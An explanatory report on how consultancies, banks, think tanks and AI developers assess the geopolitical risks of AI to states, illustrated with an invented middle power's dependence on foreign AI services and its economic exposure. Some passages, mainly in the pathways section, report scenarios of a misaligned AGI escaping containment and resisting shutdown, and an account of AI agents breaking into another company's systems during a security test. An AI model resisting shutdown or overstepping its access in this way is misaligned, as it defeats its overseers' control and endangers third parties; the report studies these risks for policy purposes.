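# How private organisations assess the geopolitical risks of AI to states

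## Who assesses AI's geopolitical risks, and for whom

Geopolitical risk analysis is the study of how relations between states, or shifts of power among them, could harm a state, an economy or a firm. It usually covers wars, sanctions, export bans and the breakup of alliances. Foreign ministries and intelligence services have long done this work for governments. Since the 1970s private organisations have done it too, mostly for companies and investors, and in the past few years many of them have started to cover artificial intelligence. In this report, an "assessor" is any non-government body, whether a company or a nonprofit, that produces such an analysis.

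### How political risk became a business

In 1977 a senior executive at one of the world's largest oil companies said the firm had two people working on political risk, which was probably one too many. *The Softness and Hardness of Political Risk* (Gould-Davies, 2019) uses the remark to show how few companies then studied politics abroad. Two years later, revolutions in Iran and Nicaragua overthrew rulers on whom Western firms had relied. By mid-1980, many new consultancies were selling yearly country evaluations for $500 to $1,500 and studies of a single investment for as much as $40,000 (von Henneberg, *Political Risk Analysis*, 1980).

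The leading product was the Business Environmental Risk Index of Frederick Haner, a former business professor. Panels of outside experts scored each country on ten factors, such as ethnic division, the balance of payments and the danger of border conflict. Haner added the scores into a single number between 1 and 100. The United States scored about 80, Singapore 73, and Iran between 20 and 30. Critics objected that simple addition ignores how the factors affect one another, and pointed out that many "country specialists" had not visited their countries recently. Von Henneberg found that companies bought the studies anyway, hoping for a tip that might help them avoid a disaster, though executives said they would not base an investment on one study alone.

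Demand for geopolitical risk assessment grew because companies had more to lose abroad. According to Gould-Davies, trade rose from 27 percent of world output in 1970 to 56 percent in 2017, and the stock of foreign direct investment rose from 8 percent in 1988 to 40 percent in 2017. For most of that time the standard tool was "country risk", which covers whether politics inside a country threatens an investment and whether the country can pay its debts. Gomart and Pont (2025) point out in *Manufacturing Risk* that this tool is poorly suited to assessing what countries do to each other. That weakness became expensive for companies as sanctions multiplied after the 2008 financial crisis. The sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 forced many companies to leave Russia and sell what they owned there.

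Banks, management consultancies and the big audit firms have since set up geopolitical services. The business is still small. Kenneth Jacobs, who ran the investment bank Lazard until 2023, doubted it would ever become a market of several hundred million dollars and saw it as a niche within wider consulting. The industry's record is also mixed. Gomart and Pont recall analyses from late 2021 and early 2022 according to which Vladimir Putin had nothing to gain from invading Ukraine. They attribute the error to a habit of reasoning from economic interest and leaving out what leaders want.

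### Why AI entered the field

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train and run these systems on "compute", the chips and data centres that do the calculating. Both terms now appear in geopolitical reports, in large part for financial reasons. *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025), from the American bank JPMorganChase, estimates that AI-related stocks had supplied 80 percent of earnings growth and 90 percent of growth in capital spending in the United States since November 2022. Investors in American shares are therefore exposed to anything that might interrupt the supply of chips.

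Governments have their own reasons to want AI's geopolitical risks assessed. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and both countries' armed forces want AI. Matan Chorev, who directs research on global and emerging risks at RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, gives another reason in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*. He expects AI to frustrate the many states that had hoped for more freedom of action in a world with several centres of power, because no emerging power has the combination of chips, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. He also expects the United States and China to find dominance harder to achieve than they had hoped, because they will still need other countries' resources and markets.

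As of December 2026, the strongest models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. Computer security is the clearest case of an AI capability that matters between states. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. In November, Anthropic made a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for access. A state could use the same capability to attack, and JPMorganChase's analysts expect China to develop comparable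 technology.

Many assessors look past today's systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but they define it differently. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) uses a loose definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, and does not judge whether or when such systems will arrive. It supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what would follow for the United States and China. Anthropic prefers the term "transformative AI", which it pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre and expects by 2028. Two reports that warn about "advanced AI" may therefore mean quite different systems, so comparing their conclusions requires checking their definitions first.

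### What the commercial assessors sell

Eurasia Group, a New York consultancy, is a pure political-risk firm. It says its clients range from hedge funds and institutional investors to family businesses and the largest multinationals. Its *Political risk advisory* service offers them daily research, private briefings, workshops and the right to telephone an analyst with a question. Its *Geotechnology* practice covers AI, including the rivalry between the United States and China, government regulation, and AI's energy demand.

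The firm also publishes a free list of ten "Top Risks" each January, which advertises the work it sells. The 2026 edition ranks AI eighth, under the title "AI eats its users" (Eurasia Group, 2026). The entry concerns AI companies that, under pressure to justify their valuations, adopt business models that damage social and political stability. The firm does not consider superhuman machines the near-term threat. This is a one-year judgement for people who run businesses, so it does not contradict an assessor who worries about AGI in 2030, though a reader who sees only the ranking might think it does.

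Banks and asset managers do similar work for their existing clients. JPMorganChase opened its Center for Geopolitics in May 2025 under Derek Chollet, who had held posts in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, and named the rise of AI among its subjects. Clients reach the centre through their bankers, who arrange calls, small meetings and one-to-one conversations. Much of the centre's written work is public, but it can leave out what the bank has learned privately. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), JPMorganChase's study of the AI contest between the United States and China, states that it relies only on public material and uses none of the private findings from the bank's own tests of Mythos.

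BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has a research arm, the BlackRock Investment Institute, that writes for the firm's portfolio managers and clients. BlackRock's *Geopolitical risk dashboard*, which is free to read, tracks ten risks. It scores each risk by the attention it receives in brokers' reports and financial news, and the firm's specialists rate its likelihood as low, medium or high. A risk can score high for attention even if the specialists think it unlikely, and vice versa.

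Some advisory firms mainly sell the expertise of their staff. American Global Strategies promises clients direct contact with former senior officials, and says its staff have more than 200 years of federal government service between them. It has a practice group for technology policy and AI, and advertises its discretion. Company executives go to such firms to learn what a government is about to do and how it would affect them. Larger firms also hire former senior officials. McKinsey, the management consultancy, has a geopolitics council co-chaired by the former secretaries of state Antony Blinken and Condoleezza Rice, and Rice also advises JPMorganChase's centre.

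Gladstone AI's founders came from the technical side, having run an AI start-up. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they concluded that AI progress was about to speed up sharply and that the American government did not know it. According to *Avoiding extinction*, an interview by GZERO Media, Eurasia Group's media arm, they briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to junior staff. The company had four people when it won a State Department contract to assess the risks of advanced AI. The assessment eventually became public, and the company then turned it into a guide for Congress (Gladstone AI, 2024).

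Most commercial advice stays private because the client has paid for it. Outsiders can see the annual reports, dashboards and occasional long studies, but not what Eurasia Group tells a hedge fund about a particular country, so they cannot easily tell whether the paid work is better than the free work.

### Developers and nonprofits

Companies that build frontier AI also publish free geopolitical assessments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models by training on their outputs, and democracies hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does not act, and China catches up or pulls ahead. The paper is written for American policymakers and recommends specific measures. Anthropic knows things about its own models that no bank or think tank can know, but it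 also has a commercial interest in the outcome. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as settled doctrine.

RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Council on Foreign Relations are American nonprofits funded by donors rather than clients. Some of these donors also assess geopolitical risk commercially, including JPMorganChase, which supports CNAS (CNAS, 2026). The three organisations matter because they publish much of the open work in this field and explain their reasoning so that others can dispute it.

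RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies what governments and companies should do before and after AGI appears, and has run hundreds of simulation games for officials, executives and academics. CNAS's August report lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, control of the world's information, new weapons, loss of control over the AI itself, and political upheaval that follows from any of these. The report stresses that a state that built AGI would still have to put it to profitable or military use to gain dominance. The Council on Foreign Relations has contrasted America's enormous investment in computing power with China's planned spread of AI through industry, where nearly half of the new manufacturing equipment sold in a year had some form of machine vision, predictive maintenance or autonomous control.

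### An investor's question and a foreign ministry's

The same few terms recur in all this work, and assessors do not always distinguish them. A risk is the chance of a harm. The economist Frank Knight reserved the word for chances that people can measure, and called the rest uncertainty. Gomart and Pont observe that, by this standard, geopolitics is mostly uncertainty. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for the arrival of AGI. Exposure is how much a state or firm stands to lose if an event happens, regardless of how likely it is.

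A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future, made to test plans, and does not by itself include a probability. A forecast attaches a probability to an event that someone can later check. Many published statements fall in between. Eurasia Group wrote in January 2026 that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada would not be extended, updated or killed that year. Readers can check this prediction, but they can't tell how confident the firm was because it gave no probability.

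If Washington stopped the sale of advanced AI chips to a country whose banks and hospitals run on them, an investor would want to know which holdings would lose value, how fast, and whether prices already reflected the loss. BlackRock's method is well suited to these questions. It estimates an event's effect on asset prices over one month, then compares recent price movements with that estimate to see whether the risk is "priced in". If it is, the investor may have little left to do. An investor who is unhappy with the result can also sell. Gould-Davies notes that portfolio capital can leave a country at the press of a button, whereas the owner of a mine or an oil field is stuck.

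A foreign ministry is less able to avoid the risk than the owner of the mine. It would ask whether the hospitals can keep working, who else might supply the chips, what Washington wants in return and what Beijing would demand for helping. Whether markets expected the ban makes no difference to the ministry. It also looks further ahead than an investor does. CNAS writes of years and decades, and advises the American government to open diplomatic channels with China on AI and to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which are not matters a portfolio manager needs a view on. Gomart and Pont write that states act out of concern for their security and businesses out of concern for their profits and losses.

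The two sets of questions overlap. JPMorganChase tells its clients that a company's success will increasingly follow that of its home country in AI, which gives a chief executive some reason to read what CNAS writes for officials. A ministry can likewise learn from a bank where investors are exposed. But CNAS addresses its recommendations to US policymakers, and Anthropic says it wrote its framework for governing advanced AI primarily with the US government in mind. A ministry in a middle power, meaning a state with diplomatic or economic weight but no frontier AI developer of its own, will therefore find that much of the best open analysis is about another country's choices.

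## Defining the question and tracing how AI could harm a state

Assessors begin by agreeing with the client on a question that specifies a harm, a date and what the government might do. If the foreign minister of a middle power asks only whether AI is a threat to the country, an assessor could truthfully answer yes without helping the minister. After agreeing on the question, assessors work out, step by step, how an AI development could lead to the harm.

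The minister in this example serves Belmark, an invented country of 30 million people with a GDP of $600 billion, or about $20,000 a person. Belmark is an ally of the United States, but China is its largest trading partner. It has no frontier AI developer, imports all its advanced chips and buys most of its AI services from two American companies. Its banks, hospitals and ministries use those services every day.

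### Turning a worry into a question

The assessor has to decide which state's risk to assess, because the same event can help one state and hurt another. If Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, American officials might see this as a gain in security, while Belmark would lose a supply it cannot replace. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, and Joel Predd, an engineer, give their initiative at RAND a single question: how should the US government respond to the potential emergence of AGI? That question suits the government they advise. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND's European arm and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) ask how soon AGI might emerge, how it could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is ready. Belmark could learn from both papers, but neither addresses its minister's question.

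The period matters because it determines which harms and remedies are relevant. A ministry can add a second supplier within months, but a national data centre takes years to build. Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and judge it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They do not present this window as a precise prediction, but argue that if AGI could arrive within two decades, investment and institutional reform have to take account of it now.

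Every assessment also rests on an assumption about AI progress, stated or not. RAND explains in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with Mitre, that its researchers did not try to guess whether AGI would take years or decades, or would never come. They assumed only that it might come. Mitre and Predd defend this choice on the grounds that a government that ruled AGI out would have no ideas ready if it appeared. That is a good reason to think about AGI, but the same argument applies to any grave possibility, so a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on this one.

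Some assessors look for measures that make sense under every assumption. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol where participants discussed such "no-regrets" actions and the warning signs that AI was becoming more general and autonomous.

Assumptions also go out of date. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported a consensus among the experts consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. It also said that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, because data and computing power were widely available. Two years later JPMorganChase described energy and hardware as AI's new "chokepoints", meaning supplies that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the American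 ones. An assessor relying on the 2023 assumptions would have warned Belmark about the spread of AI and paid little attention to its chip imports.

Last comes the decision that the assessment is supposed to inform. Negele and colleagues address theirs to the president of the European Commission, whom they urge to commission a fuller report on preparing for AGI. In Belmark, the government must decide whether to pay for backup AI services before its main contracts come up for renewal. The minister's question can now take a form that somebody could answer:

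*Over the next three years, if frontier AI keeps improving at about its present speed and only a few American and Chinese companies can build it, how could Belmark lose most of its foreign AI services for 30 days or more, what would follow, and should the government pay for a backup?*

This narrow version of the question leaves out terrorism, war between the great powers and the possibility that AI systems themselves become dangerous, any of which might do Belmark more harm than a month without AI services. A careful assessor would go through the main ways AI could harm a state before settling on this version, to check whether it excludes something worse.

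### A rival pulls ahead

A pathway is the chain of causes by which an AI development harms a state. Assessors write out each step because a chain that sounds plausible as a whole can depend on a step that nobody has evidence for.

The most dramatic pathway begins when a rival's developers build a system with an exceptional military use. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a laboratory whose new model could do the work of a million programmers, each among the best 1 percent in the profession. The rival government would have to gain control of this capability before others had it, then find weaknesses in its enemy's networks and exploit them so thoroughly that the enemy could not strike back in cyberspace. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike". The rival could then threaten or attack with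 much less fear of the consequences.

After what Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026, there is little doubt that AI can find the flaws. Disabling every means of retaliation at once is much harder, and a country that cannot respond in cyberspace may still have aircraft and missiles. The lead might also be short. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, calls the first mover's advantage in this field significant but perishable. AI automates both attack and defence, so whoever gets the capability first can repair its own software before others attack it, or plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software. Much of that advantage disappears once the opponent has similar AI and has repaired its systems.

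A rival could also pull ahead slowly, without any decisive weapon. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. AI could, for example, change whether forces are easier to hide or to find, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones. An army built for the old conditions would then lose much of its value.

A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes an economic route to harm, which works through a feedback loop. A country with more capable AI uses it across its economy, earns more and reinvests the gains in still better AI. If the loop is strong enough, the gap between leaders and followers keeps widening and an early lead becomes permanent. Poorer countries then have less to spend on defence and less to offer in negotiations. The loop breaks if followers can copy or buy the leader's AI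 cheaply, or if the leader's own companies are slow to use the good systems it develops. China is relying partly on widespread use. According to JPMorganChase, its government wants adoption of intelligent agents and smart devices to exceed 90 percent by 2030.

OpenAI thinks that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than specific weapons. That makes the slow pathway at least as important as the sudden one, though it is harder to get a minister to notice it. The worst case for Belmark would be the one Adam Segal describes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal thinks that middle powers will never catch up if frontier AI continues to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can be used to build better AI.

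### Terrorists, machines and frightened governments

AI can also harm a state even if no rival uses it against that state. Mitre warns that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to people without training how to make dangerous weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. For this to cause harm, a model must contain enough knowledge to help, and its developer must have failed to stop it from helping. A person or group with bad intentions must then obtain materials and equipment, build the weapon, and release or detonate it. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, but adds that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers and that AI agents may perform some of the tasks. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether people can obtain the materials and build the weapon, so an assessor would want evidence from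 laboratories and suppliers as well as tests of models' knowledge.

This pathway gets more dangerous as capable AI becomes easier to obtain, while the risk of a permanent gap between leaders and followers gets smaller. A powerful model that anyone could download would give Belmark some independence, but a terrorist group could use it too.

AI systems acting outside human control are another danger that doesn't require a hostile state. Mitre describes an AGI, good at programming, that escapes the systems meant to contain it and operates across the internet. It is also "misaligned", meaning it acts in ways its designers did not intend. It has a reason to resist being turned off, because it could then no longer pursue its objective. Pavel and colleagues concluded that AI might in this way become a geopolitical actor in its own right. The escape is no longer purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's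 agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026, but lasting resistance to human control is a much bigger step.

The damage can spread beyond the country where it begins. If an AI from one country attacked another country's power grid, the country attacked might well blame the other's government. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) lists autonomous agents that trigger crises among the dangers that neither Washington nor Beijing will be able to manage alone. The paper gives this as a reason for the two governments to cooperate, and cites their November 2024 agreement that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

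Fear of a rival's AGI could cause a crisis even if no dangerous AI exists. One government might believe that another is close to AGI and that whoever gets there first will keep a lasting advantage. If it decides that waiting is riskier than acting, it might sabotage the rival's data centres or prepare to attack, and the rival might retaliate. Mitre notes that governments' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage as a danger to the United States. Whether such an advantage would justify racing to build AGI is a separate dispute.

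Governments would find it hard to check whether their fears about AI were justified. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it claimed was the threshold for AGI, and participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI capabilities, including those behind a Chinese programme, were true. A company seeking government money has a reason to exaggerate, and a foreign intelligence service reading its announcement may not know how much of it to believe.

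RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the model's equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. This result follows from the payoffs the author chose, so it shows what would happen if leaders saw their choices this way and is not evidence that they do. Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly and can punish or reward past behaviour. Later versions of the model include repeated play, along with "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

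### Companies with powers that states lack

The companies that build frontier AI can also create risks. According to Segal, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, so a government may first learn of a dangerous capability when a company chooses to reveal it. If many countries come to depend on a few companies, those companies can set technical and safety standards before any parliament votes on them. Segal adds that these companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or online content moderation.

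The power of these companies is limited, at least at home. Segal recounts how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently as a punishment, even while American forces used its Claude model in operations in Iran. The American government could hurt the company despite needing its product. Belmark needs the product just as much but has far less power to hurt the company.

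### Three published maps

Assessors tend to publish these pathways as a list, which readers then use as a guide to the subject. Three of the best-known lists differ considerably in what they cover. Mitre and Predd published RAND's five hard problems in February 2025, and Mitre presented them to the Senate a month later. Jacob Stokes wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, according to *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the centre's work. JPMorganChase's *The Geopolitics of AI* divides the field into seven "axes": China, the United States, Europe, the Middle East, the workforce and populism, energy and hardware, and defence.

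| Pathway | Mitre (RAND) | CNAS | JPMorganChase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden military or cyber advantage | "Wonder weapons" | New weapons | Part of the defence axis |
| Slower shift in power | "Systemic shifts", with mostly military examples | Economic growth, control of information, political upheaval | Most of the seven axes |
| Wider access to weapons of mass destruction | "Empowered nonexperts" | No separate mechanism | A passing mention |
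| AI outside human control | "Artificial entities" | Loss of control | Absent |
| Crisis caused by fear | "Instability" | No separate mechanism | No separate axis |
| Powers of private developers | No separate problem | No separate mechanism | No separate axis |

RAND's list has the widest range of catastrophes. Mitre offered it to the Senate as a rubric for judging whether the next National Defense Strategy had dealt with AGI. It works well as a checklist because a strategy that looks excellent against one problem may worsen others, and so be poor against the whole list. In the RAND interview, Mitre gives the example of a national crash programme to build AGI, which might secure America's lead but could also provoke China into a more dangerous race. A moratorium would reduce the risk of an AI escaping control, but China or another country might use the pause to overtake the United States.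 The list is much less useful on jobs, prices or domestic politics.

Stokes asks how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power, so each of the five mechanisms can work in either direction. This framing is useful because whoever builds AGI may not benefit from it. An AI that escaped its makers' control would presumably do some of its first damage in the country that built it, and political upheaval could weaken a country that was ahead economically. But comparing the two sides' gains may understate dangers that hurt both. Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, argues in a separate report that policymakers should stop thinking in terms of a race and measure the absolute risks of Chinese AI.

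JPMorganChase's axes are mostly places and resources, and it says little about the causes of catastrophe. It reports that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is backing a $77 billion AI infrastructure venture, and that China keeps 80 to 100 percent more generating capacity than it needs while American regional grids keep about 15 percent. The bank also traces a pathway missing from RAND's list. It cites a prediction that AI could displace 12 million workers by 2030, and expects job losses to feed populist movements, which may then demand protectionism and limits on the technology. It mentions weapons of mass destruction only when describing the US government's plans for testing AI systems, and does not discuss AI escaping human control.

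The omissions make sense for a bank, whose clients can usually sell or move and mainly want to know which inputs will become scarce and which countries will become politically difficult. Those clients could do little with a warning about an engineered pandemic, and no investment would protect them if AI escaped human control everywhere. A defence institute advises officials whose job includes preparing for events that may never happen, and who would be held responsible if they had not prepared. Those officials can also act on catastrophic risks through the armed forces, laws and treaties. Treating either account of the risks as complete is dangerous, because an executive who had read only the bank's report could reasonably conclude that nobody serious worries about losing control of AI.

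None of the three covers in much depth a country like Belmark, which depends on the companies of an ally whose decisions could harm it. JPMorganChase comes closest, discussing Europe's attempts to rely less on American technology. Negele and colleagues go further, warning that on its present course the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation.

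### How Belmark could lose its AI services

The assessor can now return to the minister's question with some confidence that the loss of services is a real pathway, though not the only one that matters. Written out, the chain looks like this:

1. Belmark and Washington fall out, for instance over a tax on digital services or over Belmark's trade with China.
2. The US government orders the two companies to stop serving customers in Belmark, or the companies withdraw on their own account.
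3. Access ends within days.
4. Belmark's banks, hospitals and ministries cannot move to other systems in time.
5. The disruption pushes the government into conceding the dispute or turning to China for help.

A quarrel between allies over digital rules is plausible because one has already happened. JPMorganChase reports that the United States has called European technology regulations trade barriers and used them to justify retaliatory tariffs.

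A decision to cut off services is much less certain. Segal thinks companies could do it, and JPMorganChase is watching for changes to US export controls on AI models, among other developments. But both Washington and the companies would have reasons to hold back. The companies would lose revenue. One camp in Washington wants to sell American chips and models as widely as possible so that other countries come to depend on them, and cutting off an ally would show every other customer the risk of that dependence. Segal also warns that if the American government politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology. An assessor would probably conclude that a complete ban is unlikely in an ordinary trade dispute and more likely in a confrontation over China. The assessor should also ask the companies' lawyers what the contracts and American law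 allow, since the answer may differ between the two suppliers.

If the order came, it would take effect quickly. AI services usually run on the supplier's own servers, so the supplier can close an account from abroad. A ban on chip sales would act more slowly, because the chips already in Belmark would keep running and the shortage would build up over months or years. The assessor should therefore treat the two events separately, even if the same dispute causes both.

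Having two suppliers protects Belmark if one company fails or has a technical breakdown, but not against an order from Washington, which would bind both. The obvious alternative is a Chinese open-weight model, which Belmark could download and run itself. CNAS observes that these models are growing in popularity as free and customisable alternatives to the closed American ones. Beijing could not remotely switch off a model that Belmark ran on its own machines. But Belmark would need enough imported chips already in the country to run it, and engineers to connect it to hospital and banking systems. It would also have to consider the security flaws the model might contain and how Washington would react. The government could estimate how long the switch would take more reliably from a trial in one hospital than from expert opinion.

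Belmark's financial loss would depend on how many organisations rely on the services and how long they could manage without them. The political harm may come sooner. If an American official hinted at a ban, and the minister knew that the hospitals had no backup, Belmark might drop its digital tax the same week. An assessor who counted only outages would miss this harm, because no service would have failed. Belmark's assessor therefore needs to trace the threat as a separate pathway and look for evidence of it in the concessions that other dependent countries have made.

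## Measuring a state's economic exposure

Belmark's finance ministry needs to know what losing AI services would cost, as well as how the loss could happen. Analysts list the supplies that AI in the country depends on and assess how quickly the country could replace each one. They then estimate how much output, wealth or tax revenue would disappear if a supply stopped or the AI industry got into trouble.

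### Taking stock of supplies

*The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the investment bank Lazard, was an early attempt to list possible bottlenecks in AI, and it named four: computing power, talent, data and infrastructure. Lazard's advisers observed that the US government had so far mainly used its strength in computing power against rivals, and they expected governments to use the other three as weapons too.

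*Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Ahmed and Chorev (2026), maps the layers of capability a state needs for AI to add to its power. They call this map a geopolitical AI stack. Based on it, Chorev warns that AI will frustrate hopes of more freedom of action, or "strategic autonomy". Both researchers think the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, and they advise governments to manage dependency because they cannot escape it. Lazard was more hopeful in 2023, when it thought strong AI capabilities could help Canada, Britain, France and Israel remain competitive and influential.

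The RAND argument is most persuasive about building frontier AI, which requires every layer of the AI stack. A country that only wants to keep its hospitals running during a dispute needs much less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole stack, but argues that they should not aim for self-sufficiency.

Advanced chips are the clearest chokepoint. Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones and data centres, according to a Bloomberg Economics study of a possible Taiwan crisis (2026). If those supplies had stopped in 2026, up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles would have been at risk. The study's estimate for 2030 is about 1 million, still roughly half as many, because new factories will have opened in the United States and Europe.

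Belmark's inventory might look like this, with invented entries:

| Supply | Where Belmark gets it | Chokepoint? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Yes | Years |
| Compute | Mainly the American suppliers' data centres | Yes | 2 to 4 years to build at home |
| Models | Two American companies | Partly, because open-weight models exist | 2 to 6 months |
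| Talent | Its own universities, though many graduates emigrate | No | Months to hire, years to train |
| Capital | Domestic banks and foreign investors | Not for running services | Months |
| Energy | Its own grid, with little to spare | No | Years to expand |

Models seem fairly easy to replace, but unless Belmark already has spare machines to run them on, recovery will take as long as replacing the slowest supply in the chain. An inventory should also record where the machines are, because a customer can lose compute to an attack even when it has no dispute with its supplier. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026.

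### If investment in AI collapsed

Belmark could also lose money because of AI even if every service kept running. Eurasia Group's annual risk report (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026) describes how a fall in AI shares could cause a recession. AI-linked companies supplied nearly 75 percent of the American stock market's gains in 2025, and households held more of their wealth in shares than at any time since the dotcom boom. A crash like that of 2000 could cut household net worth by 8 percent. The richest tenth of households own 85 percent of shares and account for half of consumer spending, so their losses would quickly reduce spending, which could push the United States into recession. Defaults by AI companies that had borrowed heavily would also make credit scarcer for everyone else.

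The damage would then spread abroad. Foreigners hold $18 trillion of American shares, Europe and China would sell less to American customers, and Asian chip suppliers would lose orders. Bremmer and Kupchan were not predicting this, and thought a recession might be short and shallow, as in 2001.

The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* had published both the 8 percent, which the magazine calculated itself, and the $18 trillion in November 2025. The matching figures from Eurasia Group are therefore probably the same estimate. The magazine also put the fall in spending at 1.6 percent of GDP by one rule of thumb, a step that Eurasia Group left out.

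The step from lost wealth to lower spending is the most disputed part of the chain. People spend more when their assets gain value and less when they lose it, which economists call the wealth effect. McGeever's *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending* puts American household net worth at $196 trillion in mid-2026, so an 8 percent loss would be nearly $16 trillion. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) estimates that each dollar of stock wealth gained or lost changes spending by four cents. At that rate, Americans would spend about $630 billion less a year, or 1.9 percent of GDP.

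Jason Furman, a former White House economist, thinks the effect has been closer to one cent since the pandemic, because consumption has not risen much as a share of GDP despite years of stock gains. At one cent, the loss would be about $160 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP, which might not cause a recession by itself. *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, suggests that Furman's figure is partly an accounting artefact. House prices have risen about 20 percent more than rents since the pandemic, and the national accounts treat the extra cost of owning a home as saving, though owners may think of it as spending. Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, also disagree with Furman. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, they find that consumption now responds more strongly to stock wealth than it used to, and they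 project large declines if the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, falls by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

The $18 trillion also needs careful reading, because it is the value of what foreigners own, not what they would lose. If share prices halved, they would lose about $9 trillion. Finviz's *Gita Gopinath Warns of $15 Trillion Global Loss Amid Record Foreign Exposure* reports that Gopinath, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, has warned of foreign losses above $15 trillion, about 20 percent of the rest of the world's GDP. That figure would require a much deeper crash or a wider count of foreign holdings.

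Part of Eurasia Group's chain of events came true in the autumn. Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500 fell nearly 12 percent, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 18 percent and the chip designer Nvidia 47.5 percent, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026). There has been no recession so far. In *AI Bubble Update*, the economist Jared Bernstein judged that much wealth had been lost but the wider economy was still holding up.

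This is weak evidence against the chain, because Mitra and Rapach start to worry at a fall of 25 percent and households take time to change their spending. On 1 December the S&P 500 was still about 8 percent up on the year. Investment has not collapsed either. In *Market-Driven Macro Fragilities*, also from 2026, Bernstein expected AI investment to reach about $1 trillion worldwide this year.

Households also have more to lose than Eurasia Group's figure implies. Shares made up a record 34 percent of their assets by mid-2026, so the autumn's fall erased roughly 4 percent of those assets. A repeat of the dotcom crash would probably now cost them more than 8 percent of their net worth. But shares have become cheaper, so they have less far to fall. The S&P 500 trades at about 17 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2023, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher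 as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). BlackRock's research arm treated the sell-off as a chance to buy.

A finance ministry has to distinguish lost wealth from lost output. Suppose Belmark's pension funds and savers own $60 billion of American shares. If share prices halved, they would lose $30 billion, equal to 5 percent of GDP, but if they cut annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend only $0.9 billion less a year. Belmark might lose more output through lower exports, particularly if the economy of China, its largest customer, also slowed.

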